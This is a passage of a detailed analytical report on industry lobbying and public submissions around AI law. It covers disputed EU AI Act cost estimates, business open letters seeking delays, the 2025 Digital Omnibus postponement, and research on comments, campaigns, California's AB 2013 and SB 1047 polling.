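The first big dispute over accuracy was about cost. In July 2021, three months after the Commission proposed the Act, the Center for Data Innovation (CDI) estimated that it would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years. Mueller wrote the estimate for CDI and announced it in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. CDI belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a pro-industry American think tank.

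Mueller took his figures from the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the Commission had ordered. The study starts with an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. Complying with the planned requirements would take about 343 hours of work a year, or €10,977 at €32 an hour. Extra data, security tests and a fifth of an employee's time would add €18,300. The total of €29,277 is about 17 percent of the development cost.

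They then scaled this up to the whole EU. Under the higher of two market forecasts, the EU would invest €66 billion in AI in 2025, enough for about 390,000 average systems. At €29,277 per system, compliance would cost €11.4 billion that year. Adding up the same calculation for each year from 2021 to 2025 gives €31.3 billion, which is almost certainly the source of Mueller's number.

But Renda and colleagues also assumed that only 10 percent of AI systems would be high-risk, and they subtracted the cost of work that companies would do anyway, such as checking that a product is accurate. This deduction started at about 9 percent of the cost and rose to 36 percent by 2025. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the study, accused CDI of leaving out both steps and "grossly" exaggerating the cost.

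The table shows the five-year totals under different assumptions, all based on the higher market forecast.

| Share of AI systems covered | Existing practice subtracted? | Cost, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | No | €31.3 billion |
| 100 percent | Yes | €24.2 billion |
| 35 percent | No | €11.0 billion |
| 10 percent | Yes | €2.4 billion |
| 10 percent, with the cost of outside certification added | Yes | €4.4 billion |

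Most of the gap comes from the share of systems covered. Cutting that share from 100 to 10 percent divides the cost by ten, while subtracting the cost of existing practice lowers the total by less than a quarter.

Mueller defended his estimate in Tech Monitor, where he called the 10 percent figure arbitrary and said that sectors making up 35 percent of the European economy were exposed to the high-risk rules. Even if 35 percent was right, his method would have produced €11 billion instead of €31 billion. And 35 percent was probably much too high, because the Act covers only particular uses within a sector. In education, for example, it covers software that grades students or decides admissions, but not a program that plans the school timetable. Mueller accepted, in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), that the debate "rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed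 high risk".

He could have made fairer criticisms of the study. Renda and colleagues admitted that nobody knew the real share of high-risk systems, and the Commission itself expected anything from 5 to 15 percent. Experts at one of their workshops had told them that €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists. The study also left out the cost of hiring outside lawyers and of launching a product late. These omissions could matter a lot to one company, but they don't justify the total. Doubling the hourly wage, for instance, would raise the estimate from €2.4 billion to about €3.3 billion.

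CEPS was less careful in answering another CDI claim, that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS replied that its study's numbers were "actually different" and that CDI had probably added two of them together. But the study gives a maximum of €401,450 for a company with 100 employees that has to set up a quality management system (formal procedures for designing and checking products) from scratch. CDI wrongly applied that figure to businesses with up to 50 employees. For a company of 50, the study's maximum was €319,000, or €202,000 if it already had such a system.

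None of these figures measures the cost of regulating frontier models. The duties that ITIF (2021) listed as the basis for its estimate all concerned high-risk systems. The Commission's proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and a model that costs $100 million to train is 500 times as expensive as the study's average system. Nevertheless, in March 2026 the head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE published an article titled *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026). If that figure is CDI's, it was almost five years old and was based on a draft that legislators had since rewritten.

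### The 2023 letter

General-purpose models became the main subject of dispute after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted a version of the Act with duties for "foundation models", its term for roughly the same models. On 30 June more than 150 executives and other signatories published an open letter to Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which were about to negotiate the final text.

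The signatories of *Europe's chance to rejoin the technological avant-garde* (2023) included the heads of Siemens, Renault, Carrefour and Deutsche Telekom. The only signatories who built foundation models were three founders of the French start-up Mistral AI and Yann LeCun of Meta, who later signed the academics' letter against SB 1047.

The companies wrote that Parliament's version would regulate foundation models heavily "regardless of their use cases". They were right that the rules would apply regardless of use. Krempl and Hahn report in *Business Leaders Sound the Alarm* that developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, including those to health, rights and democracy. A model for writing advertisements would have had the same duties as one for advising doctors.

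The executives also warned of "disproportionate compliance costs" but gave no estimate. Their warning about "disproportionate liability risks" was vague too. The Act would have exposed companies to fines, but a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, covered compensation for victims. The Commission later withdrew that proposal.

The executives asked instead for a law limited to broad principles and an expert EU body to apply them, in dialogue with business. They wrote that safety testing before release, labelling of AI-generated content and a duty of care "must be enforced". Krempl and Hahn reported that the signatories thought self-regulation by industry was enough, but that isn't in the letter. The executives' position was coherent, though a company that has to pass enforced safety tests may not find broad principles much less burdensome than detailed rules.

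Commissioner Thierry Breton had given the Commission's view 12 days earlier, on 18 June, arguing that regulation would give start-ups legal certainty and that this was no time to "press the pause button". Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, said he was convinced that the signatories had "not carefully read the legislative text", according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Krempl and Hahn also quote him as saying that the draft's light regime required "transparency. Nothing else". That was wrong, because the draft also included a duty to reduce risks. The executives had described Parliament's text more accurately on this point than Tudorache did.

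Francine Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the ethics of AI, had a better answer to the complaint about cost. She told Shin (2023), in *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a 'critical productivity gap'*, that without these rules the companies developing and deploying AI products would bear the full burden of compliance. For example, a start-up that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model can't inspect the training data. If the model's developer has no duty to provide information, the start-up has to run expensive tests itself or take the risk. Many of the signatories ran companies that would buy models, so the rules they opposed might have saved them money.

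The final Act came closer to what the executives had asked for. It reserved the heaviest duties for the largest models, left the details to a code that developers helped to write, and set up an AI Office inside the Commission to supervise them. The letter may have helped, but France, Germany and Italy probably mattered more. In November 2023 their governments jointly pressed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for foundation models.

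The executives also predicted that investors would withdraw from European foundation models. Mistral has since raised far more than it had in 2023, including €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the general-purpose rules took effect. This suggests that the rules in force didn't deter Mistral's investors, but it doesn't fully test the prediction, which was about Parliament's stricter version of the Act.

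### "Stop the clock"

In early July 2025, a group of business leaders asked the Commission to propose a two-year delay to the Act's rules for general-purpose models, due to start on 2 August 2025, and for most high-risk uses, due to start on 2 August 2026. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, Airbus, Mistral Ask EU to Delay Start of AI Act Rules* (2025) counted more than 45 organisations on 3 July. The copy of the letter published by the organisers, the EU AI Champions Initiative, has 58 names, 20 of which were also on the 2023 letter.

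The signatories called themselves leaders of European companies, and nearly all of them were. However, an American venture capital firm, General Catalyst, leads the initiative. The signatories included the heads of Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, BNP Paribas and the chip equipment maker ASML, and Arthur Mensch of Mistral signed again.

The letters' main factual claim was that companies would soon face rules without the guidance they needed to follow them. This was true for high-risk uses. European standards bodies were still writing the technical standards that would translate requirements such as "accuracy" into specific tests. Companies can comply without using these standards, but those that follow an official one are legally presumed to comply. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, estimated in early 2025 that most of the roughly 35 planned standards would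 be ready only at the end of that year or in early 2026, and that a company needs 6 to 12 months to put a single one into practice. A standard finished in January 2026 would have left companies six months before the high-risk rules were due to apply.

By July the outlook was worse. At the Commission's press briefing on the 4th, a reporter said the standards were not expected until summer 2026, just before the deadline. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission was also still consulting companies on how to classify high-risk systems, and would do so until 18 July.

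The argument was much weaker for general-purpose models. The signatories correctly wrote that the Code of Practice had not appeared, when it was two months late and the rules would apply in 30 days. The Commission published it a week after the letter, on 10 July, which left developers only 23 days before the duties began. But the Commission could not fine them until August 2026, and models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply. The signatories mentioned neither date. A company that needed a few months to adapt to the Code already had them, so there was little reason to delay the rules by two years.

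### The Commission's reply and the counter-letter

European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters on 4 July, "There is no stop the clock," according to the transcript of the Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). He said there would be no grace period and no pause, because the deadlines were in the law and the Commission could do very little about them.

That didn't fully answer the letter, because the companies had asked the Commission to propose a delay. It cannot suspend a law by itself, but it can propose a delay at any time. It had done so that February for rules on companies' sustainability, and Parliament and the Council had agreed within two months. Regnier's answer was also firmer than the position of Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the Act. She had said in an interview that week that a decision on delay would follow once the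 state of the standards was clear. When reporters reminded Regnier of this, he did not contradict her. Asked when the standards would come, he said, "They will be ready when they will be ready."

On 9 July, EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) urged the Commission not to delay or reopen the Act. It was signed by 43 organisations, including Amnesty International and the European consumer group BEUC, and nine individuals, mostly academics. They feared that "simplification" would become a way to remove protections, and pointed to the sustainability rules, which they said the Commission's proposals had greatly weakened.

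They also argued that companies should not benefit from late standards because "industry actors" were "mainly responsible" for the delay. The letter offers little support for this beyond research on industry's influence over the standards bodies, and companies can influence a standard's content without being responsible for its delay. The signatories also didn't explain what a hospital software company should do in August 2026 if the standards were still missing. Their case was stronger on general-purpose models, where the missing document arrived the next day.

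### Who signed the Code

More than two dozen companies had signed the Code by early August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Mistral had asked for a two-year delay to the rules weeks before it volunteered to follow this detailed code for complying with them. The two positions are compatible, since a company may prefer no rule but still want a clear way to follow an existing one.

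Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign at all. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, and he cited the "stop the clock" letter in support. Only the EU's courts can settle whether the Code legally exceeds the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, though it doesn't have to use the Code's methods, so by refusing to sign it may have replaced one kind of uncertainty with another.

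### What the EU delayed

On 19 November 2025, less than five months after Regnier's statement, the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The rules would start once standards and other support were ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Parliament adopted the AI part of the package in June 2026, according to *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026).

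| Rules | Original start | Start requested in the 2025 letter | Start under the amended Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | August 2027 | August 2025 |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Not mentioned | August 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and exams | August 2026 | August 2028 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products with their own safety laws, such as toys | August 2027 | Not mentioned | August 2028 |
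| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | August 2026 | Not mentioned | August 2026 |

The companies therefore got 16 of the 24 months of delay they wanted for most high-risk uses and no delay for general-purpose models. Mills (2026) stresses in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the high-risk duties, such as risk management and human oversight, have not changed. A company that screens job applicants with AI will have more time to meet the same requirements.

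The letter's effect on this result is hard to measure. Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, had suggested a postponement in June, and the letter itself welcomed "recent discussions" about one. The late standards would also have put pressure on the Commission without any letter. The length of the delay fits that explanation fairly well, since *Making digital regulation work* had asked for at least 12 more months on practical grounds and the EU granted 16.

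Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, complains that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels has only gained time. The civil society groups were right that a delay would come with changes to the rules, but some of those changes added protection. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains that the package simplifies duties for smaller organisations and expands restrictions on non-consensual intimate deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

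Mills's *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026) confirms that the package gave developers of frontier models no extra time, leaving the August 2026 date for enforcing the general-purpose rules in place. Since that date, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, hundreds of times the $1 million that California can seek for a violation of SB 53.

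## What research finds about public submissions and their effect on AI law

In many of the American disputes, as with the European delay, it is unclear whether the letters made any difference. Researchers have tried to reduce this uncertainty by studying many submissions at once or by following one bill from committee to committee. They have learned a good deal about who takes part and what they argue, but much less about whether taking part changes the law.

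### Who brings evidence to federal agencies

A federal agency that proposes a rule generally has to invite public comments and consider them, but legislators have no such duty towards open letters. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They kept 2,664, mostly by dropping comments shorter than two pages, and used a language model to find the sources that each comment cited. In a test on 101 comments they had marked up by hand, the model found about 90 percent of the sentences containing citations, and about 82 percent of the sentences it returned were correct.

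The table gives their statistical estimates for a comment of typical length.

| Commenter | Sources cited | Research articles cited, compared with businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 times as many |
| Businesses | 4.0 | – |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | No clear difference |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.6 times as many |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 | 3.4 times as many |
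| Universities | 9.6 | About 8 times as many |

These figures are evidence against one theory of industry influence, "information capture", in which companies gain control of a regulator by supplying more technical material than anyone else can. But trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate. Companies may leave the legal citations to their associations.

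Tran and colleagues go too far when they conclude that "AI industry actors" cite less evidence than those actors' calls for evidence-based policy would suggest. The study's business category includes companies of every kind, so it could include a medical device maker as well as OpenAI.

The quality of the evidence is harder to judge than the quantity. About 42 percent of the research citations were to preprints, which had not yet passed peer review, and this share did not differ clearly between types of commenter. Many commenters cited their own organisation's work, but 38 of the 779 organisations and individuals in this part of the analysis accounted for 55 percent of those citations. The 38 included 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses.

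Tran and colleagues did not check whether a source supported the claim attached to it. Their method would have counted the barely relevant research that NetChoice and its allies cited against SB 1047 as much as a source that supported the groups' case.

Dropping short comments also affects which group seems largest. Individuals wrote at least 8,327 of the excluded comments, and businesses were the largest group among those that remained. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of who answered government calls for comment on AI in three countries, found that individuals were the largest group in Australia, with 36 percent of responses compared with 24 percent from firms.

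### What agencies do with the comments

Many of the AI proposals in the American study have not led to a rule, so Tran and colleagues could not measure the comments' effect. They summarise earlier research on federal rules in general, which has reached mixed conclusions. The first studies found little sign that businesses had outsized influence. Later ones, with more data, found that agencies respond to comments and that businesses affect final rules more than others do. Studies that use computers to compare large numbers of requests with the final rules have found weak links or none.

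Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court. A California committee has less need for such a record, but the finding is still a reason not to assume that the letters the committee quoted in its SB 1047 analysis had much effect on the bill.

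Other researchers have found that mass campaigns of near-identical comments have little measurable effect on federal rules. The form letters about the RAISE Act may have worked differently because they went to an elected governor.

### Campaigns against AI systems

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 cases in which people challenged an AI system or the organisation behind it through lawsuits, protests, petitions and complaints. The researchers started with 87 candidates from a database of AI incidents, earlier studies and the press. They kept only cases with a specific demand, which excluded manifestos addressed to nobody in particular. One researcher classified every case, and two others each checked half. The researchers disagreed about 12 cases and resolved them by looking for more evidence.

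They sorted the outcomes into four levels:

- relief for the people affected, such as compensation
- repair or withdrawal of the system
- wider reform, such as a new law
- little or no change, or a case still unresolved

By their coding, 16 of the 43 challenges led an organisation to abandon a system, feature or project, and six had only a symbolic result or no result. The sample probably contains too many successes to give a reliable success rate, because one of the studies that supplied cases was about systems that institutions had discontinued.

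Pi and colleagues also identified six tactics that organisations used when challenged. They denied responsibility, denied or played down the harm, tried to limit who could challenge them, defended the system as the right choice, withheld information, or made slow and partial concessions. Air Canada denied responsibility by calling its chatbot "a separate legal entity". Idaho withheld information by claiming that its formula for setting disabled people's care budgets was a trade secret. The plaintiffs argued that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest cuts to their budgets, and in 2017 they won a promise that it would replace the formula. Idaho had still not fully done so in 2026.

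Two of the study's cases allow a rough comparison of what petitions and open letters can achieve. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and within months Google said it would not renew the contract. In 2023 thousands of people, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. No developer paused, and the study records the letter as having a symbolic effect or none.

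The number of names evidently mattered less than who signed and how much the target would have to give up by agreeing. Google needed its engineers and could let one contract expire, while the pause letter challenged the whole industry's business over harms that had mostly not happened yet. But the coding measures only whether a campaign got what it asked for. Pi and colleagues credit the pause letter with prompting discussion of regulation, so a letter that fails by this measure can still help produce a law.

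None of the 43 cases is a company's campaign against a bill. The case closest to a legislative campaign is the effort by victims of sexual deepfakes and their supporters that preceded the federal Take It Down Act of 2025.

### How California narrowed its training-data bill

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the objections at each stage of California's AB 2013 with the changes that followed. The 2024 law requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data.

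| Stage | Objection | What happened to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly committees | The duties were hard to meet, the definitions vague and trade secrets at risk | The definition of AI became narrower, and "a description" of the data became "a high-level summary" |
| Assembly floor | Disclosure could hinder competition, and phrases such as "but not limited to" were vague | Developers could give the number of data points as a general range; more systems became exempt, including some used in aircraft |
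| Senate Judiciary Committee | "Artificial intelligence system or service" was too broad | The bill covered only generative AI |
| Senate Judiciary Committee | Only high-risk AI should have to comply | No such limit |

The first row is the most persuasive, because a company worried about trade secrets would prefer a summary. The aircraft exemption doesn't address either of the objections beside it, so somebody else may have asked for it. The last row matters too, because listing only the objections legislators accepted would make opponents look more powerful than they were.

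Shen and colleagues write that opponents' concerns "shaped" the Senate amendments, but their evidence is that the amendments came after the concerns. They also report that the Senate limited the duties to a system's original developer. The enacted law is broader, because its definition of a developer includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a system.

Whoever caused it, the change to "a high-level summary" probably affected what companies disclosed. OpenAI complied with a short, general description, and Google with a brief statement covering services from Search to YouTube. Anthropic gave more detail, but Shen and colleagues judged that none of the three was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. Elon Musk's company xAI still sued to block the amended law, arguing that it forced developers to reveal trade secrets and violated their freedom of speech.

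### Influence without a public letter

Much research on industry influence concerns regulatory capture, in which companies come to dominate the regulator or legislature that is supposed to control them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, argues that AI regulation is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know more about it than officials do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

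For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how the industry influences American policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which issues policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, the category that best fits open letters, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. These counts reflect the experts' concerns and don't measure how often companies use each method or how well it works.

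Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that the most frequent industry narrative was "Regulation stifles innovation", the idea behind many of the forecasts about SB 1047. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, they also documented former policymakers who took jobs with AI companies, large political donations, and officials who owned shares in companies they regulated. Such ties give people a motive or opportunity to favour a company, but don't show that anyone changed a law because of them.

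Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 for assumptions about AI that participants shared, including ones that serve the industry. This approach could reveal influence that a count of amendments would miss. But if a senator and a chief executive both say that America must stay ahead in AI, the transcript doesn't show who persuaded whom, or whether both already believed it.

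Academic authors can also have undisclosed interests. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had company ties. One had co-founded World Labs, Fei-Fei Li's company, and Newsom chose Li that year to help lead his expert group. The article should have disclosed these ties to the policymakers who read it, though the omission does not make its arguments wrong.

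### Polls on SB 1047

Both sides of the SB 1047 dispute used polls as evidence of public opinion, and the results depended heavily on who ran the poll. In July 2024 the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, found 59 percent of Californians in support and 20 percent opposed. Its poll described the bill as requiring safety tests and making developers liable for catastrophic harm if they failed to take appropriate precautions. A California Chamber of Commerce poll that summer found 28 percent in support and 46 percent opposed. The Chamber's question described the bill as creating a new agency to decide how companies could develop AI, and exposing small startups to fines of tens of millions of dollars if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats".

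The Chamber's wording was much less faithful to the bill, whose duties for developers would have applied to few startups. The institute's wording was closer but left out the objections, as did the RAISE Act poll. The 31-point gap in support between the Chamber's and the institute's polls is not an exact measure of the effect of wording, because they also used different samples. To measure that effect, a pollster would have to split one sample at random and ask each half a different version of the question.

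### Why influence is hard to prove

Open letters are even harder to test than poll questions. A researcher could send private briefings to a random half of a legislature and compare the votes, but every member can read a published letter, which leaves no comparison group. Most studies therefore match requests with later changes.

A match between a letter's request and a change in a bill is stronger evidence of the letter's influence when the change was otherwise unlikely. Suppose a sponsor would clarify a vague definition 80 percent of the time after taking a letter seriously and 60 percent of the time after ignoring it, because other people have complained too. Seeing the clarification raises the odds that the sponsor took the letter seriously by only a third. Now suppose the letter proposes an unusual figure, which the sponsor would adopt 40 percent of the time after taking the letter seriously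 and 2 percent of the time otherwise. Seeing that figure in the bill raises the odds twentyfold. Anthropic's detailed requests on SB 1047 are therefore better evidence than general complaints about vagueness.

Even if a bill adopts the exact figure in a company's letter, the letter may not be the reason. The company may have chosen that figure because the sponsor's staff had already told it privately that they would accept it.

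Matching can also miss influence. If Alex Bores dropped a clause from the RAISE Act because a company objected to an early draft, the public record would contain neither the objection nor an amendment. Matching can also credit a letter with a change the sponsor already had in mind. Wiener, for example, had changes to SB 1047's definitions in mind before Y Combinator wrote its letter.

Sometimes a separate event explains the result. For example, California's new law may explain the lower penalties in New York's. A change that companies wanted may also have improved the law, so it is not necessarily regulatory capture. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has made this argument about federal rules.

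### Errors in the scholarly record

Studies of influence also need an accurate record of each party's position, which published papers do not always provide. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) lists OpenAI among the supporters of SB 1047, although the company had opposed the bill in August 2024. The paper's only source for the entry is a shortened web link that does not show its destination. The mistake may have arisen because OpenAI supported a different California bill that month, on labelling AI-generated content, or because some of its employees publicly backed SB 1047.

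The error affects the paper's argument. Chun and colleagues use the table to show that opinion on the bill did not follow the usual dividing lines. It shows the frontier developers evenly split, with OpenAI and Anthropic in favour and Google and Meta against. Once OpenAI's position is corrected, only Anthropic is in favour, and its support was tentative. A researcher who reused the table to test whether companies got their way would wrongly count Newsom's veto as a defeat for OpenAI.

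The paper contains other mistakes that a reader can check against the public record. It calls the bill's author Anthony Wiener instead of Scott Wiener, and describes Nancy Pelosi as a senator. It also reports that legislators removed the identity checks on large cloud customers, but these were still in the final bill.

Newer papers also contain mistakes. Pi and colleagues cite San Francisco's ban on facial recognition as a case where institutions dismissed a coalition, although the city's board passed the ban by 8 votes to 1. Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that businesses "most often refer to their own research", but their results show that 40 percent of the research universities cited was their own, compared with 16 percent for businesses. Businesses ranked first only in the share of their self-citations that were to preprints.
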